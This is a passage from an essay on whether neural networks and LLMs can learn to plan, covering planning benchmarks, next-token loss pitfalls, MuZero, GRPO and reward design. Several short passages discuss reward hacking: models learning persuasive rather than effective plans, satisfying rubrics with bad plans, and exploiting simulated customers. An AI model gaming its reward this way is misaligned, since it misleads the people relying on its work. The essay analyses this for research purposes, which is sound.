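The right-hand column matters most for the argument, because the renaming test had been the best evidence that LLMs only match patterns. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks after renaming, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini also reasoned for much longer when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

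A model can still recognise a problem whose names have been replaced with random ones. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognised a domain from its structure. For example, it inferred that a grid with objects to push must be the puzzle game Sokoban. This happened regularly in four domains and never in the other four, so the model could have been drawing on solutions it had seen in training. But random names reduced its score by seven tasks in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen further in the domains it never recognised.

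Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead over classical planners is less secure than the totals suggest. It beat Scorpion Maidu by 36 tasks in just two domains, making sandwiches for children with allergies and collecting spanners to tighten nuts, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. Scorpion Maidu did better in four of the other six domains, including Sokoban (22 tasks to 15) and Rovers (31 to 16), where several vehicles must share out scientific work on another planet. Using the best of the three classical planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini did.

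Sokoban requires a solver to look ahead, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a careless push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Block stacking has a safe routine that needs almost no search, which is to take every stack apart and then build the goal from the bottom up. Gemini often used this routine. Applying it correctly to hundreds of blocks takes much more than recalling a memorised answer, and people also rely on routines when they have them, though a strict critic could say that this isn't planning. The results are better evidence that LLMs can organise very long sequences of actions correctly than that they can search as well as a program designed for it.

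LLMs also can't guarantee that they will find the shortest plan. The test accepted any valid plan, but classical planners remain far ahead when the task is to find the shortest one. They also need far less computing power. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and usually finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. That difference matters for practical use, but it is little evidence about whether neural networks can learn to plan at all.

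### Conflicting results from 2026

Some models are now close to solving PlanBench. The latest version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 97% and 99% without help on four PlanBench domains, two of which use disguised names. GPT-5.4 scored between 7% and 49% on the same domains. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%, so GPT-5.4's low scores probably reflect its settings, such as how long it reasoned, more than its ability. An LLM graded the answers, and when it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores differed by about seven points on average.

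La Malfa and colleagues also found errors in a popular test of everyday planning. In its trip-planning questions, a day of travel counts as a day in both cities. GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure, so its itineraries were marked wrong. Low scores on planning tests therefore don't always mean poor planning.

In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) described block problems in English and increased the number of blocks from five to 100. By 30 blocks, Gemini 3 Flash and the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash were solving 20% or less. This is much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34 out of 45 on block problems that were often larger. Jiang and colleagues tested a weaker model and used a different kind of description, and either could explain the gap. Accuracy fell as problems grew in both studies, but it started to fall at different sizes.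 The decline now starts at much larger problems than it did for o1-preview, which struggled at 20 steps.

Jiang and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Flash translate the English description into the formal language and pass it to a classical planner. It made no mistakes, even with 100 blocks. For descriptions such as "10,000 blocks, with all the even-numbered ones in one stack", the best approach was to have the model write a short program that generated the formal description. General AI needs to plan well as a whole system, and a system that can write and run programs can use other software to do the search. This approach is close to what Kambhampati and colleagues recommended, and it weakens the argument from poor planning even where the network alone still plans poorly.

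Acting is harder for models than writing out a plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in two forms. In one, the model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted one step at a time in a simulation, where it could inspect the current state at any time. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks in the first form but only 40% in the second. In the simulation, agents kept acting without checking the state and took actions whose preconditions did not hold. The gap can't come from the simulation being harder, because an agent could always read the task, write a full plan and then carry it out.

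The rules were severe because a single such action ended the attempt, whereas a coding agent that types a wrong command usually gets an error message and tries again. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was also old and small by the time the results appeared in October 2026, so the figures probably understate what the best current agents can do. The models' failure to recognise impossible tasks is harder to dismiss. They recognised them less than 10% of the time, and o1-preview had managed only 27% on a similar test two years earlier. An agent that can't tell when a goal is impossible will waste effort on it or do something it shouldn't to achieve it.

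All these tests supply the list of possible actions and what each one does. A person who plans to open a restaurant has to discover these things, often by getting them wrong, and won't know for months whether the plan was any good. No benchmark discussed here measures that kind of planning. The nearest substitute is the evaluator METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. But it measures planning together with coding and every other skill the tasks need. LLMs may have one advantage in the real world, because they have learned a great deal about what actions are available, whereas a classical planner needs somebody to write the actions down first.

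### Which inference failed?

Neural networks have largely overcome their weakness at planning in tasks with clear rules, so Rohrer's version of the argument failed. Corrêa and colleagues didn't let the models use tools, so the planning can't be credited to a separate search program, as Rohrer had done with Go. Any trial and error happened in the text the models wrote before answering.

It is harder to decide who was right about LLMs, because their training changed in the meantime. Larger models trained mainly on text had improved at ordinary block problems, from six solved by GPT-3 to 376 by Llama 3.1 405B, but had made almost no progress on the renamed ones. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, and none with random names. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 solved 205, and 152 with random names. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training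 for reasoning is the likely cause of the improvement.

*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison, testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with and without reasoning before it answers. The model planned better with reasoning, and its score of 63.4% tied with o1 for the best in the study. Prompting seems to matter less than training. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried six prompting strategies and three ways of organising an agent, and found larger differences between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs.

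So the evidence favors the critics who said that text prediction alone would not produce reliable planning. Their explanation, that an LLM does a fixed amount of computation per token, has also held up. However, a model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering does far more computation than one that writes 20, and it can use the text to keep track of the state after each action. The constant-time argument therefore correctly identified insufficient computation as the problem, but it did not show that an LLM could never do enough.

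Valmeekam and colleagues saw o1 as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". On that view, its success doesn't contradict the claim that LLMs can't plan. The view is reasonable as a description of training, since reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was a real addition. But people could then narrow the term "LLM" to exclude every model that succeeds, much as they could broaden Christiano's "prosaic AGI" to include every method that works. In the earlier table of levels, o1 changed only the bottom row, from LLMs to LLMs with reinforcement learning. It still used deep learning, the transformer and pretraining on text.

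The evidence therefore supports the view that developers will keep using neural networks and LLMs but change the sequence of training stages. A forecaster in 2023 would have been right to argue that the method had to change because LLMs couldn't plan. If the forecaster had also concluded that general AI must be far away, the forecast would have looked bad within two years, because the necessary change was an extra training stage that developers could add to existing models.

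A forecaster could not have worked out from poor scores alone how large the change would be. GPT-4's zero out of 600 was equally consistent with a missing training stage and with a fatal flaw in neural networks. An explanation of the failure was much more useful because it implied which changes might help. Anyone who now cites a weakness as a reason to expect a new paradigm needs a similar explanation, including whether the weakness would persist with more computation, different data or another stage of training.

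### Other limits that experts saw in deep learning

Planning might be an unusually favourable case. For a wider test, we can use interviews that the researcher Carla Zoe Cremer held with 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3. She published the results in 2021. Fifteen of the experts worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science, and the rest were mostly philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. Cremer asked what limits deep learning faced on the way to a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than general AI as defined here. The experts named 40 limits, some of which overlapped.

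Cremer also identified five questions that optimists and pessimists answered in opposite ways: whether networks form abstract concepts, how well they generalise, whether they can build causal explanations, whether planning will emerge from training in complex enough environments, and whether networks must learn by intervening in the world. The table gives scores for some of the limits raised in the interviews.

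| Limit | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constructing and analysing grammatical sentences | Gone |
| Long-term planning | Mostly gone when the rules are given; weaker when agents act step by step |
| Generalising beyond familiar patterns | Much reduced on renamed planning tasks, and hard to score in general |
| Learning by acting in an environment | Now a normal stage of training |
| Needing well-defined tasks | Reduced, but reinforcement learning still works best when a program can check the answer |
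| Needing far more data than people do | Still present |

The pessimists made poor predictions about the skills they thought networks lacked. One told Cremer that "deep learning isn't going anywhere", because it suited only well-defined problems with plenty of labelled data and computation. *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the blog of the widely used software library Keras, made the bolder prediction that even with millions of product descriptions and the matching source code, nobody could train a deep learning model to turn a new description into a working program. Coding agents, which are deep learning models, now do this routinely, although they were trained in several stages and not just on matched descriptions and programs.

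The optimists were right that progress would come within deep learning, but some expected planning and reasoning to appear from scale alone. The PlanBench scores suggest that scale was not enough. One optimist thought that incremental work on attention and training on code from GitHub would lead to superintelligence. Developers did train on that code, with great success, but they have also needed several other ingredients.

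These results can't be used to estimate the rate at which limits are overcome. Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their views, not as a representative sample, and warned that they may have meant different things by words such as "abstraction" and "generalisation". Scoring the list afterwards, as in the table above, can also favour limits with clear outcomes. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) suggest reducing this problem by asking experts to agree in advance on milestones and how they depend on one another, so that reaching one serves as an early warning of larger advances. PlanBench's creators did something similar when they published the test, kept giving it to new models and reported the jump in scores.

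Sceptics have been wrong repeatedly, but *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that this doesn't mean their next prediction will be wrong. It notes that enthusiasts have a poor record too, with years of promises about self-driving cars. Each remaining limit of neural networks needs to be judged on its own.

The need for enormous amounts of data looks like a more serious limit than poor planning did. Developers could add planning with another stage of training, but the need for data comes from the training itself and makes every new skill harder to add. Pessimists in Cremer's interviews thought that only new algorithms would solve this. Developers have so far worked around it by collecting more data, generating text with other models and giving agents more practice. These methods work well where text is plentiful or a program can produce unlimited exercises, but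 much less well for skills that leave few written records and take people years to practise, such as running a company or caring for a patient.

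## What data and what loss function could teach planning?

Running a company also takes planning over months and years, and it is not obvious what training data or loss function could teach it. Text prediction has an obvious dataset, because people have written trillions of words, and an obvious loss, because the true next word is always available to compare with the model's guess. Nobody has a large collection of good year-long plans or knows a formula for scoring them. The result of a real plan arrives only after a year, depends partly on luck, and doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out.

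Written plans also leave out much of the planning. A business plan lists what its writers decided to do, but usually not how they decided or which options they rejected. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace the uneven abilities of current AI to a missing training signal of this kind. Some brain functions, such as metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and cognitive flexibility, shape people's behavior but are hard to infer from it. Large sets of brain recordings might help teach these functions, but nobody has collected them.

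Having no dataset or loss specifically for planning would be a serious obstacle if every ability needed its own. But LLMs learned grammar without a dataset or loss designed for it, because knowing grammar helps to predict text. They might also learn to plan as a by-product of training for something else, provided that planning lowers the loss or raises the reward and no easier method does so just as well.

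### Predicting the next token

The loss for text prediction is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *T* is the number of tokens, the sum runs over all of them, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true token *x*ₜ after reading the ones before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model was certain of adds nothing to the sum, one that it gave a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6.

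In principle, the next-token prediction loss is enough to teach planning. The probability of any text equals the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so a perfect next-token predictor would reproduce the writing of people who plan, including the effects of their planning. However, gradient descent may stop at a simpler predictor instead of finding this one.

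*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a small task designed to isolate the problem. A star graph has a central node with several arms, and the model must find the arm that ends at a given target. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) gives an example with ten numbered nodes. Node 4 is in the centre, and the arms are 4–8–2–7, 4–9–1–3 and 4–5–10–6. The model reads the nine links in random order, followed by the start (4) and the target (7), and must answer 4, 8, 2, 7. A person would trace the links back from 7 to 2, 8 and 4, then reverse the list.

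During training, the model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. The table shows how well a model can do without looking ahead.

| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | What the model can do | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nothing | Copy the start from the question | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | Guess between 8, 9 and 5 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 4, 8 | Follow the only link that leads out of 8 | 0 |
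| 7 | 4, 8, 2 | Follow the only link that leads out of 2 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.27. A model that guessed evenly among the ten nodes would have a loss of 2.30, so following links removes 88% of the loss without any planning. With arms of 20 nodes, the average would fall to 0.05, because only one token would still be hard. But in use, the model has no correct answer to read from. It picks an arm at random, follows it to the end, and reaches the target one time in three.

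Bachmann and Nagarajan found this in two transformers, one of them pretrained on text, and in Mamba, a state space model. Each model fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape it did no better than picking an arm at random. Given a random first step, the trained models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target. The researchers call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

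Bachmann and Nagarajan explain why the remaining loss on the first step doesn't force the model to learn to plan. To get the first step right, the model must chain several lookups, from the target back to the centre. If it has ten candidate operations for each of five lookups, there are 100,000 combinations, and one with four correct lookups scores no better than one with none. Gradient descent works by following small improvements, and here there are none. The loss on the later tokens could have taught the lookups one at a time, but the shortcut has already removed it.

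Two changes to the training supported this account. When models were trained to write the path backwards, from target to start, even small ones learned the task, because each step was then a single lookup. When the researchers hid the earlier steps of the correct answer during training, some models learned to plan on the easier graphs, but most could not fit even the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured, but did not test, that the same failure affects story-writing, where an author must plan the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the story.

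### Replies to the star-graph result

Some of the difficulty comes from how the task presents the graph. Frydenlund reproduced the failure, then kept the links of each arm together and put the question before the graph. With these changes, an ordinary next-token model succeeded in all 11 trials at every size from two to five arms. When the links were shuffled, the model failed even if it had to predict only the first step, with no later tokens on which to use the shortcut. The shortcut therefore impairs learning by using up the training signal, and the first step is hard to learn from its own loss alone.

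In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) then made the shuffled task learnable with several small changes. Hiding a random part of the correct answer worked, and so did mixing graphs of different sizes or sometimes choosing a target partway along an arm. Frydenlund argues that all of these changes give the model practice on easier versions of the same problem. They all stopped working as the graphs grew, even though the largest had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. Next-token prediction can therefore teach this kind of planning on small graphs, but nobody has shown that these fixes work at scale.

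Another remedy is to change the loss so that the model predicts several tokens at once:

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ (1/*k*) Σₘ log *p*ₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), with *m* running from 1 to *k*.

In the example, a model with *k* = 2 that has seen only the 4 must predict both 8 and 2. It can't reach 2 by following a link from 8, because it hasn't seen the 8. But 2 is next to the target, so one lookup backwards finds it, and another finds 8. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms. Next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while training to predict one extra token reached 100% with half a million examples. They also proved that the new loss leads a small transformer to work backwards from the target.

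The benefit varied on other tasks. In logic puzzles that require assigning values to true-or-false variables, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% when the model predicted seven tokens at once. In an arithmetic game, it rose only from 60% to 65%. DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, already used a version of this loss, so developers can adopt it without leaving the LLM paradigm. It may have a drawback, because *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that such losses made its models markedly worse at predicting the next token. It proposes that the model predict its own next internal state instead. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) solves the star graph with a network that reads text forwards and backwards.

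The most surprising reply is *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), which Nagarajan wrote with Noroozizadeh and other colleagues. They had a transformer memorise the links of one very large star graph instead of reading a new graph each time. They trained it on just the first step for three-quarters of the arms and tested it on the rest. By the earlier argument this should have failed, but accuracy reached up to 100%, on graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. While memorising separate links, the network had given the nodes of each arm similar internal representations. It could therefore replace the long chain of lookups with a single comparison, choosing the first node whose representation was most similar to the target's.

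LLMs store most of their knowledge of the world in this memorised form, so they might plan better with familiar facts than with a list of links in the prompt. This is speculative because the experiments used only abstract graphs, and the researchers acknowledge that similar tests in ordinary language have had mixed results.

Today's reasoning models can also get around this problem by writing down intermediate steps before answering. A model that first wrote the arm backwards would solve the star graph easily. Frydenlund found that models learned to do this when the training data contained the reversed arm, but did not discover it when they were free to write the nodes in any order. Training therefore has to supply or reward useful intermediate steps, which ordinary text often leaves out because people publish the finished version.

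### Copying experts

Developers could pay experts to record every step of their work. The loss would be much the same as for text, −log *π*(*a* | *s*), where *π* is the probability that the model gives to the expert's action *a* in situation *s*. This is imitation learning, and on long tasks its errors compound. If the model goes wrong with probability *ε* at each step and can't recover, its chance of completing *T* steps is (1 − *ε*)ᵀ. With a 1% error rate, it would complete a 200-step task 13% of the time. A 10,000-step plan would need an error rate of about 1 in 14,000 for an even chance of success.

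The number of wrong steps can also grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose a mistake puts the model in a situation that no expert demonstrated, and the model gets every later step wrong. With an error rate of *ε* per step, a task of *T* steps then contains roughly *εT*²/2 wrong steps on average. If the error rate is 1 in 1,000, that is about five wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200. Experts rarely get into the situations that the model's mistakes create, so their records contain few examples of how to recover.

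LeCun and others have used the first calculation against LLMs in general. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that it shows only how a model could fail to carry out a plan, not that it failed to learn one, and that a program that catches errors and backtracks could fix the problem. Recent results support them. *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher who helped create o1, discusses how OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, an average of 13 million each. Even with one fatal error per 100,000 tokens, an agent that couldn't recover would have had practically no chance of finishing. Agents must therefore be able to notice and repair many of their own or other agents' mistakes.

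Imitation has other limits that better recovery doesn't remove. The loss is lowest when the model matches the expert, including the expert's mistakes, so the loss alone doesn't train the model to plan better than people do. Data on long projects is also slow to collect, because a person can record only one year-long project a year.

### Learning to search

DeepMind's MuZero comes closest to having a loss made for planning. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero learned these games without being told the rules, using data it generated by playing.

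MuZero has three learned parts. One turns what it has observed, such as a board position, into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the immediate reward. The last estimates, for any internal state, which actions are promising (the policy) and how well things will go from there (the value). To choose a move, a hand-written tree search uses these parts to try out sequences of actions in imagination, 800 times per move in board games and 50 in Atari. For each position in its past games, training then minimises

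Σₖ [ error(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + error(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + error(*π*ₖ, *p*ₖ) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The sum covers the position itself and the next five moves of the game. The predicted reward *r* should match the reward *u* that MuZero actually received. The predicted policy *p* should match *π*, the share of the search that went to each action. The last term discourages large parameters. In board games, the predicted value *v* should match the final result. Atari games can be very long, so there the target is

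*z*ₜ = *u*ₜ₊₁ + *γu*ₜ₊₂ + … + *γ*ⁿ⁻¹*u*ₜ₊ₙ + *γ*ⁿ*ν*ₜ₊ₙ,

which is the reward over the next *n* steps plus *ν*, the search's own estimate of everything after that. The discount *γ*, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The policy term teaches planning. A search that looks several moves ahead usually finds better moves than the network proposes on its own, so the network learns to imitate the search. Its better proposals then improve the next search, and the cycle repeats without any human examples. The value term is also relevant to the original difficulty, because it trains the network to score an unfinished plan.

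MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also beat the best earlier system on 42 of 57 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, fits a simplified version of MuZero's loss into about 30 lines of code. Getting enough experience is harder than finding a formula. MuZero used 20 billion frames per Atari game, roughly ten years of continuous play at normal speed, and it could restart every game freely and get the score automatically. A company can't restart a year-long plan millions of times. The plan's outcome also depends on luck and on information other people keep secret, but MuZero's model predicted a single next state for each action and did not handle games with hidden information, such as poker.

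### Rewarding outcomes

Most developers of LLMs use a simpler form of reinforcement learning. The model makes an attempt *o* at a task *q*, and something gives the attempt a reward *R*. The policy-gradient formula, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, tells developers how to change the parameters *θ* to raise the average reward:

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ *R* · ∇log *π*(*o* | *q*) ].

The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of steepest increase, and E for an average over the model's own attempts. The update makes each attempt more likely in proportion to its reward. The reward can come from any source, such as a test suite, the result of a game or a customer's decision to buy. Training therefore needs only a number after each attempt, which is a much weaker requirement than a formula that scores plans.

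A raw reward is a noisy guide, since an easy task earns high rewards for mediocre attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular solution called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes many attempts at the same task and the update uses each attempt's score relative to the others:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

*A*ᵢ, called the advantage, replaces *R* in the policy gradient. The full method also limits how far each update can move the model. Suppose a checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). If one attempt in a group of 64 succeeds, its advantage is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13, so the update strongly favours the rare success. If half succeed, the advantages are 1 and −1. If none succeeds, every reward equals the mean,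 so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a dispute over whether to divide by the standard deviation. Dividing gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result. Some researchers consider this a bias and skip the division. Without it, the lone success in the example would have an advantage of only 0.98, and training would be less sensitive to rare successes, which may be the most useful signal on a hard task.

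#### How often does a batch contain a success?

If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, *n* independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate | Chance of a success in 64 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10,000 |

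If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds, about 15 batches out of 16 are wasted. This is tolerable if an attempt takes a minute. If it takes a day, each success takes nearly three years of agent time. Running attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce that total. With year-long attempts, developers could update the model only once a year.

Small differences in starting skill have a large effect on these rates. On a task that requires 20 correct decisions in a row, a model that gets each one right 70% of the time succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, and reinforcement learning will barely start. At 90% per decision, it succeeds once in eight attempts, and almost every batch contains a success to learn from. This helps explain why OpenAI's Universe came too early, and why reinforcement learning worked so well on models that had already learned from text. It also suggests that progress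 on a given kind of planning can look negligible for years and then come quickly.

Long tasks also make it harder to learn which actions caused a success or failure. In the usual form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a project fails after 10,000 actions because of one bad decision in the first week, the update also discourages all the sensible actions. Averaging over many attempts eventually separates the good actions from the bad, but longer tasks require more attempts. GRPO saves computation by omitting the value network, which in MuZero estimates how well things will go from a given point. To train on much longer tasks, developers may have to bring back something like a value network or reward intermediate results.

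### Planning that no loss names

If planning can be a by-product, networks whose loss has no term for planning should show signs of it. MuZero is only a partial example, because its loss did include imitating a search. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained network choose moves in Atari games almost without search. It still played well, and they concluded that the policy had learned to "internalise the benefits of search".

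The puzzle game Sokoban provides a clearer example. In 2019, DeepMind researchers trained a recurrent network to play it with ordinary reinforcement learning, without tree search or a model of the game. The network solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect if it were working out a solution. In 2025, another team showed that a network of this kind represents the routes it will push the boxes along, and does so several moves in advance. When they altered these representations, the network's behaviour changed to match.

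Similar evidence exists for text prediction. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a rhyming couplet, often had candidate rhymes active inside the network before it began the second line. When they suppressed the candidate "rabbit" in one couplet, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Next-token loss had therefore led the model to choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it, though Bachmann and Nagarajan had given good reasons to doubt that this loss would do so. Ordinary text probably made this possible because it contains rhymes and arguments of every length and difficulty, including the easier versions that the star-graph task lacks.

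These plans cover a line of verse or a small puzzle, and good predictions don't guarantee a sound internal model. A transformer trained on lists of Othello moves turned out to represent the board internally, but a more recent one predicted driving directions in New York almost flawlessly while its internal map contained impossible routes. Still, the planning examples refute the strong version of the objection, that a network can't learn to plan unless someone supplies a dataset and a loss for planning. Year-long plans lack a practical source of feedback on whether they work.

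### Tasks that no program can check

Unit tests and proof checkers give reliable rewards with little effort, but most plans that matter have no such check. One substitute is to train on human preferences, using rewards from a reward model. This network gives each answer a score *r* and learns from people's choices between two answers, with the loss −log *σ*(*r* of the preferred answer − *r* of the other). Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a lead of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer that answer. An LLM can learn from these rewards what people like in a plan. But people who read a plan for a new business can judge only whether it sounds good, so the LLM may learn to write persuasive plans instead of effective ones.

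Developers can also have an LLM grade the answers, often against a written list of requirements called a rubric. If requirement *j* has weight *w*ⱼ and the grader gives it a mark *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1, the reward is Σ*w*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σ*w*ⱼ. A rubric for a product launch might give three points for a budget that adds up, two for obtaining legal approval and one for a fallback if sales are slow. A plan that misses only the legal approval scores 4/6. Partial credit eases the sparse-reward problem, because even when every plan in a batch fails, some can score higher than others. But a plan can meet every listed requirement and still be bad, which is the same problem OpenAI's researchers saw with the boat that circled to collect points.

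Grader errors do the most harm when good plans are rare. Suppose a grader accepts every good plan and wrongly accepts 1% of bad ones. If one plan in ten is good, 92% of the accepted plans are good, and training on them should help. If one plan in 1,000 is good, only 9% of the accepted plans are good, so training mostly reinforces whatever made the grader accept bad plans. A grader that is adequate for improving an existing skill may therefore be useless for teaching a new one. LLM graders can also be inconsistent, like the one in La Malfa and colleagues' planning tests.

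The remaining option is to build an environment in which plans have consequences, such as a simulated company with customers, suppliers and a bank balance. A simulated year can pass in minutes, and the final balance is easy to check. But the reward is only as good as the simulation. A model might learn to exploit the way its simulated customers behave, much as it can learn to satisfy a rubric, and whoever builds the simulation has to know enough about real companies to make it realistic.

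### Does practice on short tasks carry over?

Developers would not need year-long training tasks if models that practised on short tasks could then handle long ones. MuZero's results in Go are encouraging. In training, it looked only five moves ahead and searched for about a tenth of a second per move, but it still benefited from searches a hundred times longer and did as well as a search that used the game's true rules. In Atari games, longer searches soon stopped helping, perhaps because MuZero's model of those games was less accurate. Frydenlund's results on star graphs are also less encouraging, because even models that had practised on a mixture of sizes struggled as the graphs grew.

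Researchers disagree about how far the skills of LLMs carry over. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra imagines why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. In his scenario, models have become very good at whatever people put into a benchmark or training environment, but these still differ from reality. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some skills that generalise beyond the training tasks. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, points to models' weaker judgement and says they can't check their own work well enough. On tasks without an outside check, that weakness would let errors compound again.

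The Navier–Stokes proof is the strongest evidence for carry-over. The agents had to divide up a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, then combine their results. Nobody could have trained them on past solutions to it. OpenAI has not released the model, so outsiders can't compare the length of its training tasks with that of the proof.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. They call these first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models. The comparison with OpenAI's result is not entirely fair, because conferences also reject most papers by people and few evaluators could afford 130 billion tokens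 per attempt.

Both projects were long, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. An agent can check each small step of a proof as it goes, so it can discard a bad idea within minutes. A research project also requires judging which question is worth asking and whether a result is interesting, and an agent may not learn that it misjudged these until the reviews arrive. If this explanation is right, models will first learn to plan well over long periods in work with frequent, reliable feedback, such as software and mathematics. Progress will be slower in work such as corporate strategy, where a manager may wait years for a result and then not know which decision caused it.

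## Why might current methods lead all the way to general AI?

Developers have overcome much of LLMs' weakness at planning by adding training stages, and many people expect further additions to supply whatever general AI still needs. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in essentially every field. Byrnes disagrees, and complains that many of them readily agree that training methods might change but answer every other question about the future as if they won't.

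### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use a lot of computation have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge of a subject. Much of AI's history fits this pattern, including the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning and the self-taught AlphaZero's victory over the chess engine Stockfish. If the pattern continues, developers who already have a general method should give it more computation instead of waiting for an insight into intelligence.

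Byrnes (2020), in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, accepts the lesson that the best solution to a problem will be a general method, but argues that this doesn't mean every general method will solve every problem if it gets enough computation. A plain network in which each layer feeds the next is a general method, but no amount of computation would let it do what MuZero or a transformer does. So the lesson favours learning over hand-written rules without establishing which way of learning is enough. It may even count against LLMs, which get most of their knowledge from human writing. David Silver, who wants systems to learn from experience alone, can cite the lesson in support of his approach with at least as much justification as supporters of LLMs can for theirs.

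Byrnes also explains why more computation might not make up for using the wrong method. Some neural networks can imitate any algorithm, but the imitation can be far too slow to be practical. AlphaZero used tree search because DeepMind's engineers wrote the search into it. A standard recurrent network that had to discover tree search during training would use a parallel chip to imitate a step-by-step computer that in turn imitates a parallel search. Byrnes guessed that this might be a million times slower. After readers objected, he narrowed the claim from neural networks in general to any particular architecture.

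In his post, Byrnes predicted specific weaknesses in transformers with "very low confidence", and since 2023 the post has carried a warning that he may no longer agree with it. One weakness was that a fixed number of layers limits how long a model can deliberate. Reasoning models have largely escaped this limit by writing out their thoughts. A more serious weakness was that transformers need so many examples that they would struggle to learn or create concepts that people don't already use. Byrnes doubted that a future GPT could properly use a physics concept such as quantum capacitance after one good explanation, and doubted even more that it could invent the concept. He thought it could work flexibly with the text in front of it, but that this would take it only "a couple steps" beyond familiar ideas.

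### New ideas in mathematics

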